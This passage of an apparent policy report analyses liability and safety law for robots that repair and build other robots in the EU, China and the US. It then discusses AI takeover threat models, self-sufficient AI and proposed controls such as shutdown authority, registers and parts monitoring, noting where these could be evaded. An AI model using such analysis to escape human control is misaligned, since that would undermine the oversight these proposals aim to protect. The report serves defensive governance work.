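Importers and distributors face a stricter test, because they count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who refurbishes used robots could therefore take on a manufacturer's full responsibility more easily than a factory that repairs its own robots.

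The new edition of ISO 10218 doesn't automatically solve these problems for makers of robot arms. Its European version, published in March 2025, matches its clauses to the requirements of the old directive. Manufacturers can presume that following a standard satisfies the new regulation only after the EU has cited the standard for that purpose.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed these duties. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment must comply from 2 December 2027, and those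 inside products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's first annex must comply from 2 August 2028.

Factory robots don't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules by August 2028, because the amendment that set that date also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* confirms this reading of the move to Section B. The 2028 date could still matter for products that remain in Section A, such as toy robots.

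According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the transferred requirements include the AI Act's design rules for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They do not include Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it. Manufacturers may therefore have to design robots that a person can oversee, even though nothing in the AI Act requires a factory to appoint that person. National workplace law might still require it.

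A fleet manager could also fall under the Act through its rules on employment. It would count as a high-risk system from December 2027 if it assigned tasks to human workers on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits. The employment rules would not apply if it assigned tasks only to robots.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The Machinery Regulation mostly covers what companies must do before an accident, while the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation afterwards. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

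An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive treats software as a product, so a software developer can be liable as well as the company that built the robot. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if the defect comes from something the manufacturer still controls, such as an update.

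A factory worker could find it very hard to prove a defect in a neural network. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect when the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

### When one robot repairs another

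Suppose a factory in the EU buys two humanoid robots in 2027. Robot A later replaces robot B's worn arm and installs new control software. A week after that, B's new arm hits a worker and breaks her wrist.

Robot A cannot be the manufacturer, because the law recognises only people and legal entities such as companies. Which company counts depends on what A installed:

| What robot A installed | Is it a substantial modification? | Who is B's manufacturer? |
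|---|---|---|
| An identical arm and an update planned by B's maker | No | B's original maker |
| Another company's arm that adds no risk | No | B's original maker |
| A heavier arm, so that B needs extra measures to stay upright | Yes | Whoever carried out the modification |
| Software that makes B faster, so that it needs a new person detector linked to its safety controls | Yes | Whoever carried out the modification |
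| Software that makes B worse at noticing hazards, but requires no new guard or stability measure | Arguably not | Probably B's original maker |

The last row may show a gap in the definition. The software increases the risk, but the remedy would be better training rather than a guard, a protective device or a stronger structure. B's maker could then remain its legal manufacturer even though someone else had changed how B behaves.

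It can also be unclear who "carried out the modification". If the factory owns A and decided on the repair, the natural answer is the factory, just as it would be if an employee had used a wrench. If a service company sent A, that company probably becomes the manufacturer. The question is harder if A itself chose the heavier arm because the usual one was out of stock. A court would most likely still look to the company that operated A, but that company might learn of the change only after the accident.

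If the modification was not substantial, B's existing declaration of conformity still covers it. Otherwise, the new manufacturer must assess B again and declare on its own responsibility that B meets the rules. If the modification affects only one machine in a linked group, only that machine needs a new assessment. If the new software includes a self-learning safety function, an outside body must be involved. Any new assessment should come before B goes back to work, so a factory that lets robots make unplanned changes overnight could be breaking the law.

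Reviewing unplanned changes to robots could become a large burden. If 10,000 robots each needed three repairs a year and 1% of the repairs involved an unplanned part or program, somebody would have to judge 300 changes a year. At two working days each, that would occupy nearly three full-time engineers. A fleet of a million robots would need about 270.

Annex III requires machines to record changes to their software. The log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload, but for software-based safety systems with self-learning behaviour, data on safety-related decisions must be available for only one year. An injured worker normally has three years to sue from the time she knows about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. If she waited two years, the record of why B failed to stop might already have been legally deleted.

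Some of the most useful evidence would come from A, the robot that made the repair, rather than B, the robot it repaired. Investigators would want to know which arm A fitted, how tightly it fastened each screw, which software version it was running, whether it tested B afterwards, and who authorised the repair. The rules on B's logs don't clearly require all of this, so a careful factory would keep a repair record for each robot.

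**Who would pay?** The worker could have claims against several companies:

- the maker of the arm, if the arm was defective
- the developer of the control software, if that caused the blow
- the company that modified B, unless the defect was in a part that the modification did not affect
- B's original maker, if the defect existed at the time of sale or came from something it still controlled
- the maker of A, if a defect in A made it fit the arm badly.

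If several companies are liable for the same injury, an injured worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can argue over how to split the cost. The factory isn't liable under the directive merely because it employs her. In some countries, such as Germany, public accident insurance compensates workers and largely replaces claims against the employer. The insurer may then try to recover its costs from the manufacturers.

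### China's standards

China is writing many more standards specifically for humanoids than the EU or the United States, though most of them aren't binding. In August 2026 its industry ministry, MIIT, published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would cover testing, safety and ethics, and give robots unique identifiers. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the national market regulator has also approved six humanoid standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings. That standard's code begins with GB/T, which means it is recommended rather than mandatory.

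In June, Xinhua reported proposals for industry standards on assessing how well humanoids work in home-appliance plants, and on after-sales service for humanoids and embodied AI. The service standard could eventually influence who may repair a robot and what they must record.

Binding rules may follow. On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed writing nine mandatory national standards, including ones on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design for humanoids. The notice, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), gives the public from 3 to 9 December to comment. The standards are still only planned, so manufacturers do not have to follow them yet.

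The ethics standard is mostly about homes and care. Xinhua reports that it would limit emotional companionship and require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot. Two other provisions matter more for factories. The first would give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter, which would help investigators identify robot B. But they couldn't tell from the code that B had a new arm unless somebody had linked the arm to that code. The second would require owners to permanently destroy a robot's data when they scrap it. This protects privacy, but it could destroy evidence if a factory scrapped a robot soon after an accident.

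### American workplace rules and bills

The United States has no general law on robot safety, and OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. OSHA relies on broader rules, under which employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, put guards on dangerous machines and lock off the energy supply during maintenance. The driverless forklift that crushed a worker while he was clearing debris shows why the last rule matters.

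Voluntary standards set out detailed safety requirements. The American version of ISO 10218 is called R15.06, and work to adopt the new edition was under way in early 2025, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. A separate series, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, says the series covers single robots, fleets and, since 2026, the duties of the companies that use them. The standards are not law, but OSHA can cite them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

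Legislators have focused more on the pace of work and on software that manages people than on the robots themselves. California has required large warehouses to disclose their work quotas since 2022. The federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act, introduced in 2024, would have added national rules on quotas and required OSHA to write a standard on strain injuries, but it did not pass. Such rules could help reduce the sprains and strains that rose in Amazon's robotic warehouses. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human review when software disciplines or dismisses workers. A bill in Massachusetts would ban most people from fitting weapons to robots.

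In the United States, compensation for workplace injuries depends mainly on state law. Workers usually can't sue their own employer, because an insurance scheme pays them instead, so lawsuits tend to target the maker of the machine. If robot A repaired robot B in Ohio and B then injured a worker, a court would have to decide whether the repair had changed B so much that its maker was no longer responsible. The US has no national equivalent of the EU's definition of substantial modification to guide the court.

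### Where the rules assume a person

ISO 10218 is written on the assumption that the operators in a factory are working adults. Its second part covers their protection during installation, programming, maintenance and repair. The Machinery Regulation also defines an operator as a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. It requires instructions to be in a language that users easily understand. A robot might be able to follow those instructions, but the machine's manufacturer doesn't have to test this.

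The American rule on locking off energy requires an "authorized employee" to apply the lock before servicing a machine. If robot A worked on robot B in a closed cell, the rule might not apply, because no employee would be in danger. It would apply as soon as a technician went in to help. She would then have to make sure A was also locked off, even if the job sheet listed only B.

The EU rules for autonomous mobile machinery allow a machine to work without a permanent operator. If the machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor is a person, who may stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, either directly or through a device such as a camera. One person supervising 200 robots could comply by opening the right camera view before each command, but would have little chance of watching the other robots at the same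 time.

These rules do not forbid a robot from repairing another robot. They mainly make some company responsible for the result, and their requirements for safe maintenance are meant to protect technicians rather than to check their work. A good technician who replaces an arm may also notice a cracked bolt in the shoulder, so a company that gives the job to a robot needs another way to find such defects.

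## Proposals for overseeing robots that make robots

Product-safety law requires manufacturers to show that their robots are safe for the people around them. A robot industry could meet this requirement and still grow so large, with so few workers, that whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Proposals for dealing with that problem are much less developed than product-safety law, and most come from other fields.

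### Takeover and concentrated power

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar argue that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Today, an AI system that acted against people would still need them to run power stations and replace failed chips, but it would not need them if robots did this work. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect faster industrial growth to make an AI takeover possible sooner.

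They also argue that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Binder calculates that a two-year head start would mean four times the production if output doubles every year, but only 1.6 times if it doubles every three years, the slowest case in his table. A country that began with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the fourfold gain just to match it.

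In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but still win the industrial race. They suggest that twice a rival's GDP could be worth a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance. The Cold War is a reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union kept up in nuclear weapons with an economy roughly half the size of America's.

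Binder also worries about power within countries. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to answer to the public. Rulers who live off oil can often ignore their people, and he fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive such a change. Binder thinks factories might need more people at first, while robots were scarce. If so, citizens would keep their bargaining power for some years and could use it to secure rules that would remain after that power faded.

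### How long machines will need people

Both dangers are smaller while machines depend on human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long that dependence will last. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee writes about AI and robotics. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and growing in number if every human died. That would require full closure, in which machines build and run everything they depend on, including mines, power stations and chip factories.

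Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He gives three main reasons:

- **Repair.** A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth using, however well it works until then.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.
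- **Scattered tasks.** Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, or in a particular crawl space, to do the 1% of the job that a robot can't.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the unwritten knowledge because chip production is such a profitable bottleneck, and that more capable AI could work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. The evidence from factories supports Lee on repair, since none of the robot makers discussed earlier reports robots routinely replacing worn motors in other robots. Cotra's forecast also includes a path in which very advanced AI invents tiny, partly biological machines. Lee's objections barely apply to that path, and there is little evidence for or against it.

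AI's dependence on people protects better against extinction than against takeover. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would tolerate it. Cotra would therefore track how many people are needed to sustain the AI population, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. The number also matters for Binder's argument, because a ruler who needs only a thousand workers can pay them well instead of having to keep ten million cooperative.

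### Where the proposals come from

| Proposal | Origin | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that can't copy themselves unaided | Nanotechnology | Manufacturers, insurers and inspectors |
| Serial numbers and registers | Robotics, for safety and liability | Industry ministry |
| Human approval of new production lines | AI governance, where some propose licences for large training runs | National regulator |
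| Monitoring of scarce parts | Controls on nuclear material and AI chips | Customs and export-control agencies |
| Independent shutdown authority | Industrial safety and AI governance | Regulator or court |
| International limits | Arms control | Treaty members |

Of these proposals, only the registers were first proposed for robots, and they aren't meant to control how fast robots multiply. Cotra's headcount comes closest to addressing that problem, but it is a measurement rather than a control.

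### Designs that can't copy themselves unaided

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, began drafting safety guidelines at a workshop in 1999 because it was worried that molecular machines might multiply out of control. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build a copy of itself. Designers can make a safer machine by leaving out some of the machinery or some of the instructions.

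A machine with a "vitamin architecture" depends on imported parts that it can't make itself, while one with a "broadcast architecture" doesn't store the instructions for building. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that sends each step to many simple builders, which can't do anything on their own. In a robot factory, each arm would wait for authenticated instructions for the next robot, and production would end when the central computer stopped sending them.

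Broadcast control would stop a builder from replicating out of control, but it wouldn't restrain whoever controlled the central computer. An AI system or a dictator in that position would command every builder at once, which could concentrate power further. Robot makers are also moving away from broadcast control, because vision-language-action models can store skills in the robot itself. The protection from vitamin parts, which builders can't make themselves, also weakens as closure (the share of their own parts that builders can make) rises.

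The guidelines also suggest audit trails, built-in termination dates and encryption that makes a plan unreadable if it contains a copying error, Freitas and Merkle report. The encryption is meant for machines that might mutate and evolve, which is a remote concern for factory robots. Termination dates would be easier to apply to factory robots, which could stop work on a set date unless a regulator renewed their permission.

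Self-copying may be the wrong thing to regulate. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls it a poor criterion for judging whether a machine could run away or be hijacked. Experience with larger robots supports this. Cornell's self-copying cubes were harmless. A plant that makes 10,000 humanoids a year would be a valuable target for a hijacker, even though it can't copy itself.

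The weak point of these proposals was enforcement. Jacobstein offers scorecards on which organisations rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, and suggests that later versions could rely on random inspections, insurance requirements and penalties. Voluntary rules can work, as they did when privately funded biologists kept submitting genetic-engineering experiments for review although they didn't have to. But rules for machines that don't exist yet attract little political support. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, among other things. Under the final law, the study only had to determine whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

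### Serial numbers and registers

China launched a register of humanoids in 2026. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) reports that by June more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies had received 29-character codes. Under the accompanying standard, companies must register every humanoid sold or used in China. A service company needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then relink the robot's code and retest the robot. In the earlier example, investigators would be able to learn from the register that robot B had a new arm.

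In November the industry ministry published a draft that would extend the codes to all types of robot. The national standard behind the codes is voluntary, but the draft would in effect make it binding, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026). Manufacturers would have to permanently mark each robot before it left the factory and register the code within 20 working days (中财网, *工信部发文，事关机器人*, 2026).

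A register would help with recalls, accidents and stolen robots, but it would be less useful for tracking robots that make robots. A robot that stayed in the plant to build others might never "leave the factory", so the final rules should specify whether it needs a code. The humanoid register logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, but these data don't show what job a robot does. An extra entry stating whether the robot makes robots, parts or factories would be easy to add and very informative.

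### Approval of new production lines

A regulator could require a person's approval before a company opened a line on which robots make robots. That person could refuse, or set conditions such as a minimum number of staff. The requirement would also slow growth, though in Binder's model even long delays wouldn't stop it.

China's draft contains something close to an approval threshold. 中财网 reports that a manufacturer's requests for codes in one year normally can't exceed 300% of its output in the year before. A company that needs more can apply with evidence of its production, and a new company can use its planned capacity. The ministry's stated aim is to prevent safety risks, not to limit growth, and the threshold would be too high to flag rapid growth. It would let a company triple its output every year without a special application. In Binder's central case, the economy doubles every 10.6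 months, or grows 2.2-fold a year, so a company growing at that rate would never reach the threshold.

The limit also applies to each company separately. China may make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to the 证券时报 headline *今年我国人形机器人产量有望超过10万台 产业加速进入规模化落地新阶段*. That is over six times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in 2025. An industry can grow that fast through new entrants even if no established company triples its output.

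Companies could easily avoid a threshold based on plant size by opening several small plants. A regulator that approved a line only once would also miss later changes. PrimeBOT's assembly capacity rose 24-fold in 37 days, and a software update could let robots take over a task that people were doing at the time of approval. Approval would work better if it lapsed when capacity doubled, when robots began making a new kind of component, or when staffing fell below an agreed level.

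### Monitoring scarce parts

Counting the parts companies buy is a good way to check what they report about robots. If a company buys 600,000 planetary reducers and each of its humanoids needs six, it could build 100,000 robots. If it registered only 40,000, inspectors would have to ask what happened to the other 360,000 reducers.

Jacobstein notes that nuclear controls have partly worked because the raw materials are scarce, whereas advanced nanotechnology could use carbon, which is abundant. Robots fall between the two, since steel and aluminium are easy to get but few companies make the chips and precision reducers. Reducers are also used in other machines, so their makers would have to report who bought them.

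This control would weaken as robots learned to make the parts themselves. Tesla already says it is inventing new ways to make gears. Chips should remain a useful control for longer because they are much harder to manufacture, but a company could stockpile them before a government cut off the supply.

### Independent shutdown authority

A regulator or court could have the power to stop a robot factory without its owner's consent. The simplest method is to cut off its electricity, but this would no longer work once robots had built a separate power supply. A remote stop command would be faster but would give intruders another target, and humanoids would need time to stop without falling.

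If robots had termination dates, a regulator could stop them by withholding a renewal, even if no command could reach them. But a fault in the renewal system could also stop thousands of working robots, and the Wuhan robotaxi failure shows the danger of making machines depend on an outside signal. Renewals that lasted a month would give engineers time to fix such a fault, but the robots could then keep operating for up to a month after a regulator decided to stop them.

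The kind of ruler Binder fears could use the same power to close a rival's factories. Requiring both a regulator and a judge to agree would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to emergencies. Whoever held the power would need to test it regularly on part of a working plant, because an owner's assurance that the stop works is weak evidence.

### What regulators could measure

The production-feedback number is the number of new robots each robot contributes per year, divided by the fraction of robots retired per year. Suppose a million robots are in use, each lasts five years, and the industry makes 400,000 new ones a year. The retirement rate is then 0.2 a year. If robots do a tenth of the work of making new ones, each contributes 0.04 new robots a year, and the production-feedback number is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. If robots do half the work, it is 1.

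This makes the number a reasonable early warning but a poor test of independence. If robots did 95% of the work, the number would be 1.9, yet production would still stop if the people doing the other 5% stopped working. The number can also give false alarms in a young industry. When most robots are less than a year old, perhaps only 2% are retired in a year, and using that rate instead of 20% would make the number ten times too high. Regulators should instead use a robot's expected life, though nobody yet knows what that is for humanoids.

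Human hours per robot are easier to understand but, like XPENG's 80% figure, could mislead unless they covered the whole supply chain. Multiplying hours per robot by annual output gives an estimate of the workforce. Making 10 million robots a year would take 10 million full-time workers at 2,000 hours each, but only 100,000 at 20 hours each. If hours per robot halve in the time that output doubles, the industry can grow without more people, which would be a clear warning sign. The estimate is not the same as Cotra's headcount, because some of those workers might be convenient rather than essential.

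To calculate these figures, regulators would need companies to report:

- how many robots they made, sold, kept for their own use and scrapped
- how many of their robots work on making robots, parts or factories
- human hours, including those of contractors and remote operators
- purchases of reducers, chips and other scarce parts
- how often people have to step in, and the longest time each line has run without them.

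Official statistics couldn't replace these reports. The US survey behind Binder's input-output tables takes place every five years, and the latest tables cover 2017. If output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold between surveys.

Regulators could also run a drill in which people stay out of a plant and its main suppliers for a week while inspectors record what stops first. This would directly test how much the plant depends on people, and the result would be much harder to fake than a percentage. The drill would be expensive, and a week is too short to reveal the need for rare repairs.

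### International limits and relocation

Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation would never fade, and he concludes that "someone would say yes." Jacobstein similarly argues that a 99.99% effective ban on nanotechnology would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it, and that overly strict rules could drive research underground.

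This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against registers and reporting, because a company wouldn't abandon a good site and its suppliers just to avoid reporting data. Governments could therefore start by collecting data, which would give them better evidence for deciding whether stricter limits were justified.

Countries could also deny market access to companies that break the rules. Freitas and Merkle report that the Foresight guidelines recommend giving those who ignore them less access to technology and customers. This would work against a company that sells humanoids abroad, but it would do little against an industry whose main customers are its own factories, as Binder expects during the fastest growth.

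Withholding machine tools, chips and reducers would be more effective, but only for a time. Suppose a permissive country had 1% as much of this equipment as the countries that had agreed to limits, and could import no more. If its stock doubled every year and theirs stayed the same, it would catch up in less than seven years. The main suppliers would therefore have to join a shared limit early and use the delay to persuade the permissive country to join too.

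Governments would accept such limits only if they could check that others were complying. A comment on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* warns that somebody could build the first large self-copying machines in secret, and cites an estimate that such machines might double every five weeks. At that rate, one machine would become a million in just under two years. Nobody has built anything close to this. With present technology, a self-sufficient industry would need mines, power stations and chip factories, which are hard to hide. A smaller plant would have to buy parts that inspectors could trace. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a declared car factory had begun making robots, since converting one can take as little as six months.
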